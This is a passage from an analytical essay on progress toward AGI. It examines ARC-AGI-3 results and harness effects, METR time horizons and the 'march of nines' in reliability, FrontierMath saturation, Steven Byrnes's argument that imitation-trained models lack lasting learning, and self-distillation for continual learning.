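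### ARC-AGI-3 and other evidence from 2026

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games without instructions, provides strong recent evidence of a jagged profile. Its designers left out the cultural knowledge that language models usually rely on. Earlier in 2026, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Ordinary human testers can work out essentially all of these games by playing them, while models that could write professional software failed almost completely.

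The next OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Yet the same model had beaten the commercial game *Pokémon FireRed* and a randomised challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's training data ended. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* attributes part of this contrast to the test software. ARC Prize uses a simple set-up, or harness, to expose models' shortcomings and compare companies fairly, whereas developers tune their own harnesses to each model's quirks.

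On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the one that uses OpenAI's context management. The model can still keep notes in the standard harness, so Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* overstates the handicap when it says the test strips out the model's memory after every move. OpenAI's harness preserves the model's reasoning and compresses long histories so that the model can reuse earlier work, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

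This difference affects the score more than reasoning effort does. The Next Web reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one. In games it solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in OpenAI's. The 37-point gap between the two headline scores shows how much a language model's apparent intelligence can depend on what information stays available to it.

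The fairest measure of improvement between models is the very large rise from 7.8% to 62.7%, because both scores come from the standard harness. Many headlines compared 7.8% with 99.9%, a gap that reflects better software as well as a better model. According to ARC Prize, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize observed it turning each game into a compact set of logical rules, written in a shorthand it invented.

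ARC Prize describes carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning. All the levels belong to a single session, so this is a narrower sense of the term than gaining lasting knowledge through use. A system could get a perfect score and still score zero for long-term memory storage.

Learning within a session also has limits. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), from the research group of TikTok's owner, let five models work on 134 real-world tasks for 12 hours and tracked how their performance improved with experience. It rose quickly and then flattened. The fitted curve levels off at 55% for Claude Opus 4.8 and at 60% for GPT-5.5, and both models were halfway to their ceilings in under an hour. (The ceilings are extrapolations, and the models are older than Astra.)

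Astra's other scores also vary. Business Standard lists 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of automating multi-step workflows. Each test has its own difficulty, so the gap between the scores doesn't show Astra's relative ability at the two kinds of task. Without human scores on the same tasks, nobody can tell which result is further below a competent person's.

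### Few gaps left, or nothing general underneath

People who accept these results still draw opposite conclusions from them. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) take the optimistic view in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*. Khoja co-authored the Hendrycks definition, but he was writing for himself. They asked what kind of advance would recover each of the points that GPT-5 had lost. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% in about 15 months, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are, they improved from 38.8% to 59.7%. GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30% of the questions in a test of obscure facts, but Anthropic's models hallucinated much less often.

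They conclude that ordinary research and engineering will probably close every gap except lasting memory, which needs a breakthrough about as big as the first reasoning models of 2024. Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and 80% by the end of 2030. Because a model can't reach 95% without lasting memory, his forecast depends on that breakthrough. Their evidence is also weaker in places than their conclusion suggests. The best models of 2025 were barely better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible, and for this gap they offer only a general expectation that progress in other areas will carry over.

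The pessimistic view is that language models have a huge number of separate skills but no general ability behind them. On this view, the gaps can't be counted, because they lie wherever the training data runs out. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) came close to this view when it described the reasoning of frontier systems as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage". If their reasoning is limited in this way, these systems should fail at tasks from which the designers have removed familiar knowledge.

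For some months, results on ARC-AGI-3 matched the pessimists' prediction. Then Astra solved most of the games on the standard harness, and the strong form of the pessimistic view is now hard to defend. OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games, because some of the games are public and the format was known, although ARC Prize keeps the games used for the headline score unpublished. Such training could teach good habits for exploring small worlds with fixed rules. It could hardly teach the specific rules of games Astra had never seen, and Astra worked those out in fewer moves than most people need.

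Older evidence supports the same conclusion. Khoja and Hiscott report that the top models of 2025 did worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test made of visual patterns. When someone described the same patterns in words, the models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The models could find the rules, but their trouble seeing the pictures had lowered their reasoning scores too, so the number of low scores can overstate the number of separate problems.

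Comparing models with one another gives a less certain answer. A 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models and 12 tests found that models' capabilities are correlated, as human abilities are. Psychologists take this pattern in people as a sign of general intelligence. But models with more pretraining computation tend to do better at everything, which would produce the same pattern even if every skill were separate. *GIM* (2026), a test with seven cognitive categories, found that models with similar overall scores had noticeably different strengths and weaknesses. This is mildly encouraging for optimists about language models, because a weakness that one model has and another lacks is unlikely to be built into the approach. The same reasoning doesn't apply to lasting memory, which all of them lack.

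The biggest worry for the optimists should be that nobody has a complete list of the gaps. Burnell and colleagues also name ten human faculties, but theirs include attention, metacognition, social cognition and learning in general. They found large holes in the available tests for exactly these four, and they published no scores for any real system. A list of abilities may show only one zero because people test what they already know how to test. Diario TI's *¿Es GPT-6 Astra una AGI?* reports that the AGI Society marked some capabilities as having no comparable evidence when it reviewed Astra. The missing evidence leaves open whether Astra is good or bad at these things, so advocates of language models can't assume that it is good at them.

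The evidence supports the view that the best systems have some ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, beyond applying memorised skills. They use this ability unevenly, partly because of poor perception, and they retain almost nothing of what they learn by using it. Whether this poor retention is a routine engineering problem depends on its cause, which the scores can't show.

### Humans are jagged too

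When critics point to jagged profiles, advocates reasonably reply that people have them too. A brilliant historian may be very bad at mental rotation. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) summarises evidence that a person's processing speed peaks at about 18 or 19 and then declines, while knowledge holds steady or grows well into old age. Todd points out that employers cope with uneven abilities by hiring specialists, and they don't require skills unrelated to the job.

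The reply points out a flaw in the 100% standard. Hendrycks and colleagues say that a perfect score represents mastery of every tested ability, which goes well beyond having a college degree. They do not report scores for a sample of educated adults. If the typical graduate would get 85, then GPT-5's 57 was closer to human level than it looks, and a language model might match an ordinary educated person well before it reached 100.

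Burnell and colleagues propose giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then recording what percentage of them the AI beats on each of ten faculties. Beating the median person on all ten is harder than it sounds. Most people would fail, though nobody doubts their general intelligence. Suppose, for illustration, that scores follow bell curves and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. The chance that a randomly chosen person is above the median on all n faculties is then 1/(n + 1), so only one adult in eleven would manage it on ten. A lower correlation would make such people rarer.

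Still, people's abilities are uneven to a different degree and in a different way from those of language models. Healthy adults vary in how well they remember yesterday, but an adult who scored zero would have a serious disability. People can also improve where they are weak. An accountant who moves into management is bad at it for a while and then usually improves, because she retains what she learns from experience. Lasting memory lets people repair their other deficiencies, and GPT-5 got no points for it. Assembling a team of specialised language models doesn't solve the problem either, since none of them would remember last week's work without notes.

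## Judging whether the last gaps take the longest

GPT-5's score of 57% on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues does not show how long the remaining 43 points will take. GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, which came out 29 months earlier, and at that pace a later model would reach 100% in early 2029. But 23 of the 43 missing points belong to the three abilities that did not improve between the two models. If each ability instead continues at its own pace, reasoning would reach full marks about a year after GPT-5 and working memory about seven years after it, while those three abilities would never improve. The same scores support both forecasts, so the disagreement is about pace, especially whether progress slows as systems get close to human level.

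### Why the end could be the slowest part

Engineers count reliability in nines: 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts failures to a tenth but gains fewer percentage points than the one before, so it looks like a smaller achievement. The Technium, Kevin Kelly's blog, reports workplace folklore that getting from 99% to 99.9% takes as much time and money as getting from 90% to 99%. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, thinks the same is true of AI. He calls the work "a march of nines", in which every nine takes the same effort and most of the effort still lies ahead after an impressive demonstration.

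One cause is that unusual cases add up to a large share of the work, even though each one is rare. Suppose a job involves a million kinds of situation, and that the second most common kind comes up half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. A system that has mastered the 1,000 most common kinds can handle 52% of the situations that come up. Mastering 10,000 kinds raises that to 68%, and 100,000 to 84%, so each gain of 16 points takes ten times as much learning as the one before.

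These illustrative figures assume that the system must learn each kind of situation separately, which people don't have to do. A driver who has never seen a sofa on a motorway still brakes for it. The better language models handle unfamiliar situations, the weaker the argument from rare cases becomes, and GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games suggest that they have improved at this.

Developers also have good reason to take the easy gains first, and if they do, the past pace of progress overstates the future pace. This would be a strong objection if their effort were constant, but it has grown greatly each year, so the objection mainly counts against forecasts that assume spending can level off while progress continues.

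In October 2025 the podcaster Patel, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, asked Karpathy why useful AI agents would take ten years rather than one or fifty. Karpathy answered that the problems were tractable but difficult, and that his estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions in the field. He said agents lacked several things, including skill at using a computer and continual learning. Agents have since become much better at using computers, but they still lack continual learning.

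### The record of driverless cars

Karpathy's main precedent is the driverless car. Carnegie Mellon University had a van that could steer itself in 1986. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By May 2024 it was selling 50,000 rides a week. Liberal.gr's *Waymo* reports that weekly rides had reached 500,000 by March 2026, across ten American cities with about 3,000 cars, which works out at a doubling every six or seven months.

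Waymo has kept expanding, opening in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026. That brought its total to 14 cities according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026), or 13 metropolitan areas according to *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026). In late October the company announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage within a week, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026). State data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) show 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 357,000 a week.

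That is still a small business. Uber completed about 13.5 billion trips in 2025, a weekly average roughly 500 times Waymo's in March 2026. Waymo's cars have no passenger for nearly half the miles they now drive in California. Federal agencies have been investigating how the cars behave around school buses, and San Francisco officials worry about stranded cars that police or firefighters sometimes have to deal with. Karpathy said in 2025 that self-driving was "nowhere near done", partly because remote staff still help the cars.

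The history supports Karpathy about the delay. A driverless public service came 34 years after the van and 11 years after Google started its own project. There is less support for the idea that every later step is equally slow, because rides grew tenfold in under two years once the cars were good enough for a paid service.

Driving is also an unusually demanding comparison. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so a car must be extremely reliable before it can responsibly be left to drive unsupervised, and a mistake at speed is hard to undo. A model that writes a faulty program can often run it, see the error and try again. Karpathy regards professional software as safety-critical too, and exempts only casual programming. He is right about a bank's payment system, but much intellectual work goes through drafts that somebody checks before anyone relies on them.

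### What each nine costs under a constant failure rate

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) offers a way to quantify the march of nines. It uses data from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and gives the same tasks to AI agents. METR summarises each model's performance as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. A 50% horizon of 12 hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours. The model itself usually finishes several times faster (METR, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*).

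Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of failing during every minute of the human's working time. Success then decays as radioactive atoms do, and the 50% horizon h is the half-life. The chance of success on a task of length t is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Turning the formula round gives the longest task that the agent completes with probability p:

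t = h × log₂(1/p)

METR (2026) measured a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The table rounds this to 12 hours and shows how much the horizon would have to grow for a model to complete a full working day's task of eight hours at each success rate. The horizon doubled every seven months on average from 2019 to early 2025, according to METR, but the recent pace is closer to four months.

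| Success rate | Share of 50% horizon | Longest task if h is 12 hours | Doublings needed to reach 8 hours | Months, at 4 per doubling | Months, at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.322 | 3.9 hours | 1.1 | 4 | 7 |
| 90% | 0.152 | 1.8 hours | 2.1 | 9 | 15 |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 10 minutes | 5.5 | 22 | 39 |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 1 minute | 8.9 | 35 | 62 |

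So a model that completes half of all 12-hour tasks is 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. Starting from February 2026, that length would reach eight hours by December 2027 at the faster pace and by May 2029 at the slower one.

Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by ten. Recovering that factor of ten takes 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster pace and 23 at the slower. This is the constant effort per nine that Karpathy describes, and it follows from the formula even if the underlying progress doesn't slow. Someone can therefore expect horizons to keep doubling on schedule and still expect the last few percentage points of reliability to take longer than all the earlier ones.

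The schedule may not hold. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post, suggests that the fast growth since 2024 may depend on how quickly companies scale up reinforcement learning, and that they probably can't keep scaling it up this way for much more than another year. It considers a scenario where doubling times return to seven months in 2027.

### What METR measured

Ord's formula predicts that a model's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR has measured both, so the prediction can be tested. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

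| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction from a constant failure rate | | | 0.32 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, corrected for errors in task lengths | 7 hours 38 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes | 0.17 |

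METR's original paper on the method, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, or ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. All of these are below the prediction, so models fail on fairly short tasks more often than a constant failure rate implies. The newer models look worse than the older one by this measure. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled 3.6 times and the 80% horizon only 2.2 times, as one would expect if reliability came last.

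But some of that widening comes from METR's choice of curve. The curve assumes almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few careless failures there flatten the whole fit, raising the 50% horizon and lowering the 80% one. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours. METR also corrected for errors in the task lengths using several curves, and the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% one then ranged from about 0.17 to 0.23. The shortfall against 0.32 is probably real, but it may not be growing. In METR's original paper, the two horizons doubled at almost the same rate, the 50% one every 207 days and the 80% one every 204.

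METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When METR (2026) released that set, 31 of its 228 tasks were eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. Estimates of shorter horizons are also imprecise. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. Leaving out publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because of a handful of machine-learning problems it was very good at.

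In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with the warning about 16 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that the organisation now needs tasks that take 16 hours to five days. Until it has them, its data can't show whether progress on long tasks has slowed since the spring of 2026.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be harder than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks of about 2 minutes and tasks of about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

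Developers more than kept up as further gains became harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon had already passed 30 minutes, and over the following year the best horizon doubled about every three and a half months, or every four months using the corrected figure for Opus 4.6.

### Bad luck and inability

Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ), which lets the failure rate change during a task. The rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is below 1. Hamilton got κ values of 0.6 to 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans, and took the lower human value as a sign that people are better at correcting their errors. In February 2026 Ord, who had believed the rate was constant, accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that it probably falls during a task.

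That improves the outlook for very long tasks but shortens the estimated horizon at high reliability. With κ at 0.6, a 50% horizon of 12 hours implies a 99% horizon of 37 seconds, compared with ten minutes under the constant rate. Raising that to eight hours would take 9.6 doublings, or 38 months at the faster pace and 67 at the slower. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's Weibull curve, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times longer. He calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR does not publish them because measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short.

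An agent's failure rate can also seem to fall as tasks get longer even though it is constant within each task. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour for some agent and the other half have a half-life of 100 hours. The agent succeeds on 75% of tasks that take one hour. If the failure rate were the same for all tasks, it would succeed on only 5% of those that take ten hours, but it succeeds on 47% because it still completes nearly all of the easier kind.

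Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves of success against task length can't distinguish this situation from one in which failure rates really do fall, or even from one in which they rise. Repeated runs of the same task can help, because they show whether an agent fails consistently. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, Zhao's estimates suggest that the chance of failure grows more than proportionally with task length. In the newer data, the result depends on where the human completion times came from, and the effect disappears for tasks that people were actually timed on. Zhao suggests that such an effect could arise because errors compound as a task goes on, or because human time understates how hard longer tasks are for AI.

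Repeated runs also show that many failures aren't bad luck. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data had the same result every time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs were independent.

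The effort needed to make a model almost perfectly reliable depends heavily on whether its failures are random or consistent. If a model has an 80% chance of success on each attempt at a task, and somebody can recognise a correct answer, three independent attempts raise the chance of success to 99.2%. This takes more computing time but no new ability. If the model instead always fails on the same fifth of tasks, a thousand attempts still leave it at 80%. Developers then have to improve the model itself, and some consistent failures might persist however much more of the same training it gets.

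### How reliable AGI has to be

Most definitions of AGI ask for human performance, and humans are less reliable than the talk of nines (99%, 99.9% and so on) suggests. Ord reads METR's chart of its human testers as showing about 50% success on tasks of an hour and a half, and still above 20% on 12-hour tasks. By that standard, a model that is 99% reliable on day-long tasks would be far more reliable than humans. The comparison makes the models look somewhat better than they should, because METR's testers were skilled contractors working quickly on unfamiliar problems. People who know a job well would fail at it less often.

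A system therefore doesn't need three or four nines on long tasks to count as AGI under the educated-adult definition or DeepMind's comparison with the median skilled adult, though it does need them before a company can let it handle payments or prescribe drugs unsupervised. The march of nines is a better argument that AGI will take a long time to change the economy than that it will take a long time to arrive.

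Steven Byrnes's test, running a company with no human help, depends much more on very long tasks. If a person and a model both had a 50% horizon of 12 hours, and Hamilton's curves are right, the person would succeed at a 100-hour project 22% of the time and the model, with κ at 0.6, about 8%. On the same curves, the gap would be wider for a project of several years, though METR has no tasks anywhere near that long. Ord points out that the human advantage may also be partly an illusion, because the testers differed in ability, and mixing strong and weak testers has the same effect as mixing easy and hard tasks.

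### A test that models finished quickly

FrontierMath is the best counterexample to the idea that progress is always slow at the end. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, created this set of original mathematics problems, of which Tier 4 is the hardest part. When Epoch launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, after which Epoch declared the tier saturated.

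The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 Tier 4 problems, after addressing errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems across all tiers. Correcting errors can raise a score without any improvement in the model, but it can't explain much of this rise. If 42% of the original 50 Tier 4 problems were faulty, and every fault caused a right answer to be marked wrong, models could have scored on only 29 of them. The 2025 score of 5% would then have been about 9% on those 29 problems. The failure rate would still have fallen from about 91% to 2.4% in 14 months, a factor of nearly 40.

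That is 1.6 nines, at about nine months per nine, which is faster than either pace in the table. The score didn't stall for long below the top, which it should have done if the last problems were much harder for AI than the rest. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also rose steeply during 2026, though Astra still scored well below the top on the standard set-up.

### What benchmarks leave out

Even a perfect benchmark score is weak evidence that a model is highly reliable. If a model solved all 43 problems, its true failure rate on similar problems could still be as high as 6.7%, at the usual 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand problems, it would have to solve about 3,000 in a row. Nobody is going to write that many research-level mathematics problems for this purpose.

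The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. FrontierMath's problems have definite answers that a computer can check, and METR's tasks come with complete instructions and automatic scoring. Reinforcement learning works best under these conditions. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the work that developers can most easily train models to do, which partly explains the rapid progress on them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

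Advocates of language models can reply that critics have often pointed to hard problems that remained, and that models usually solved them soon after somebody turned them into tests. This reply is fair for mathematics and unfamiliar games, but much weaker for work that nobody can turn into such a test. A founder, for example, may not learn for a year or more whether a decision about what to build was right, and by then many other things have affected the result. A developer training that judgement by trial and error would get only a few results from each attempt, all late and hard to interpret, whereas a model practising mathematics can get thousands of clear results in a day.

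## Testing whether the remaining gaps need a different kind of learning

If the remaining gaps close slowly, language models will still reach AGI, but late. Steven Byrnes argues in three steps that some of the gaps will never close, because language models learn in the wrong way.

1. Most of a language model's ability comes from imitating people. Reinforcement learning adds comparatively little.
2. An imitator with fixed weights can reproduce what a person knows, but not the process by which that person learns more.
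3. Humans invented language, mathematics and science with nobody to copy from. A group of language models with fixed weights, left to itself, would not.

Premise 2 of the head-start argument fails if all three steps are right and developers have no good way to add the missing kind of learning. In 2026 Byrnes defended the three steps more than the claim that developers have no good way to add it. He presented steps 2 and 3 as a narrow point about imitation and told readers not to infer from it that language models can't scale to superintelligence, although he still believes they can't.

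### How much reinforcement learning adds

In pretraining, the model has something to learn from every token, because the text shows which token came next. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers gives one verdict per attempt, right or wrong, and an attempt can run to thousands of tokens. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

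bits of information, where one bit settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. That is one bit when p is 50% and 0.08 bits when p is 1%. Suppose, in round numbers, that an attempt takes 10,000 tokens and that each token of human text teaches one bit. Pretraining then delivers at least 10,000 times as much information per token. Byrnes gives a similar figure. If reinforcement learning took half of all training computation, he estimates, it might supply only 0.01% of the information that training puts into the model.

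Byrnes also measures each stage of training by how many times it doubles the chance of success. Say an untrained network has one chance in 10^100 of completing some task by luck, and pretraining raises that to 0.1%, which is about 322 doublings. Reinforcement learning then raises the chance to 90%, which is about ten more doublings. The numbers are illustrative, and Byrnes agrees that the last ten doublings separate a model that almost never works from one that usually does.

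Some bits are more useful than others, but counting them treats them all the same. A model uses many of them for facts such as which pastry a town is famous for. A general method, such as checking a result and backing up when it is wrong, may need very few, since a programmer can write a complete reinforcement learning algorithm in about 500 lines of code. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) makes the related point that when a model is trained on one task after another, a method that gives more detailed feedback isn't always better.

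Byrnes cites AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and go by playing against itself and within 72 hours surpassed what human players had worked out over centuries. He uses it to show how much knowledge reinforcement learning can build, and how far short of that it falls in language models. But AlphaZero also shows that a low rate of information per token doesn't permanently limit how much reinforcement learning can build. It did, however, have a perfect simulator that could play millions of games and identify the winner of each, which most human work lacks.

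Byrnes finds another clue in the notes that models write while they reason. The reward depends on the answer, not the wording of the notes, so heavy reinforcement learning should let the wording drift away from human language. The notes are still mostly readable, which is fair evidence that reinforcement learning hasn't completely rebuilt the models. It is weaker evidence against smaller changes, since a mathematician with a new idea also writes it down in familiar words.

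### Whether it creates abilities the model lacked

One way to find out is to let a model attempt the same problem many times, both before and after reinforcement learning. If the training only makes existing abilities more reliable, the earlier version should also succeed eventually. A model with chance p per attempt succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

so even a 0.1% chance becomes 63% over 1,000 attempts. Yue and colleagues ran this comparison in 2025. They found that the earlier version could generally solve the same problems, if not on the first try then within about a thousand.

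Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reported the opposite in the same year. They trained a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, on unfamiliar reasoning tasks, using reinforcement learning for an unusually long time. The trained model succeeded every time on some tasks that the original model had always failed.

Byrnes isn't persuaded that this shows a new ability. Suppose a problem takes 20 correct steps in a row and the original model gets each one right 10% of the time. Its chance of solving the problem is one in 10^20, so nobody will ever see it succeed. If training raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the chance becomes 36%, although the model has not learned any new steps.

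The calculation is sound, but it still supports most of the case for language models. A system that goes from never finishing a job to finishing it one time in three has, for an employer's purposes, gained an ability, and much of research and engineering consists of long chains of familiar steps. The system may not have gained any new ideas, though. Consistent with this, an interpretability study co-written by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that reinforcement learning mainly taught models when to use reasoning moves they already had, such as backtracking. All three experiments used open models far weaker than those of late 2026, so they may understate what reinforcement learning does now.

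### What a frozen model can learn from its context

Byrnes illustrates step 2 with a program that learns an Atari game by trial and error, changing its weights over a million rounds. Suppose a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, is trained on the whole process to predict the program's next move, and its developers then freeze its weights. To keep imitating the program, the transformer would have to reproduce a million rounds of weight changes using only its activations, the temporary signals that pass through a network as it runs. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could work out the program's learning rule and run it, but Byrnes thinks no real transformer could.

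He says the same of people. A language model can imitate somebody who has spent a month on introductory category theory, because such people have written plenty of text. But it can't imitate the month of learning, at least not in a way that would carry over to imitating someone who spends years building a field that nobody has written about.

Byrnes uses a thought experiment to argue that a model can learn only so much from its context window, the text it can read at once. A model is trained on text with all linear algebra, and everything that depends on it, removed. The textbooks are then put in its context. Each sentence in them relates one unknown concept to another. The model passes the text through a fixed number of layers to choose each token of its answer. Byrnes argues that understanding eigenvectors takes more sequential steps than there are layers, because the model has to understand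 matrices and matrix multiplication first. He thinks writing notes wouldn't help, because on the next pass the model would understand the notes no better than the textbooks. He predicts that the model would fail to solve hard problems that the books don't already answer.

Critics think he underrates the notes a model writes for itself. The token produced by the last layer is fed to the first layer on the next pass, so a model with D layers that writes T tokens can carry out up to D × T steps in sequence rather than D. Each token carries little information back to the first layer, at most 17 bits if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. But reinforcement learning might teach a model to write explanations that its early layers can use, to try several, and to notice when one isn't helping. This would be slow and messy, although people discovered linear algebra through a slow and messy process too.

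Nobody has run the experiment, and both sides agree that current models would do badly. The indirect evidence is mixed. Astra's shorthand for the rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games suggests that a frozen model can build and reuse some new concepts, though each game has only a few rules. In *EdgeBench*, the models' improvement soon flattened, as Byrnes would expect.

### The sealed data centre

Step 3 is to consider what a group could achieve with no outside help. Billions of people over thousands of years built language, science and a $100 trillion economy without anyone giving them training data. Byrnes imagines sealing a "country of geniuses" inside a data centre with a virtual world to live in. After the equivalent of 100 years, he would expect entirely new sciences and schools of philosophy, but not if the group were language models with frozen weights, however much text each could hold in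 its context. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, has suggested that longer contexts might be enough, but Byrnes replies that no context window could make GPT-2 as capable as GPT-5.

The comparison is uneven because it lets the people's brains change but keeps the models' weights fixed. A real group of AI researchers, human or artificial, would have computers and could train new models on whatever it discovered. Byrnes answers this objection separately. He believes a closed group of language models could not both come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. When a reader raised a recent system that seemed to do this in mathematics, he noted that it relied on proof-checking software to determine what was true, but he left the question open, writing "Time will tell!"

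The definition of AGI also matters. Very few well-educated adults have founded a science, so a system could meet the educated-adult standard and still achieve little in a sealed data centre. Critics of Byrnes add that automating AI research may not require a century of new concepts, because there are still plenty of easy improvements to find with the existing ones. Byrnes's own standard, building a large company unaided, requires more learning on the job, but still much less than inventing physics.

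### Changing the weights after deployment

Much of this argument doesn't apply if developers keep updating the weights. The traditional obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on a new task ruins its performance on earlier ones. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) reports small-scale tests of a method that largely avoids this problem.

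One model plays two roles. As the teacher, it sees a question x together with an expert's example answer c. As the student, it sees only the question. The student writes an answer y, and training then moves the student's probability for each token towards the teacher's by minimising

L = E[log(P_student(y | x) / P_teacher(y | x, c))]

where E is the average over answers that the student itself wrote. In ordinary fine-tuning the model copies the expert's words. Here it practises on its own, so its behaviour changes less. In a check on one task, which was to pick the right software tool for a request, seeing an example raised the teacher's success from 42% to 100%. Its outputs moved only about half as far from the original model's as they did after ordinary fine-tuning.

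In the main experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on chemistry questions, tool use and clinical reasoning, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, each skill deteriorated as soon as training on the next began. With self-distillation, the model learned and kept all three skills, and its scores on six general tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding held steady. They also taught a model about natural disasters of 2025, using Wikipedia articles written after its training data ended. After self-distillation, it answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after ordinary fine-tuning. It was also close to perfect on indirect questions, such as which countries had needed humanitarian aid, while the model given ordinary fine-tuning did poorly on them.

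These are good results for the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero, but three skills are far fewer than a person learns over a career. The method also used about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning, and it had trouble turning a model that didn't reason step by step into one that did. Its results improved relative to ordinary fine-tuning as models grew, from worse at 3 billion weights to four points better at 7 billion and seven points better at 14 billion.

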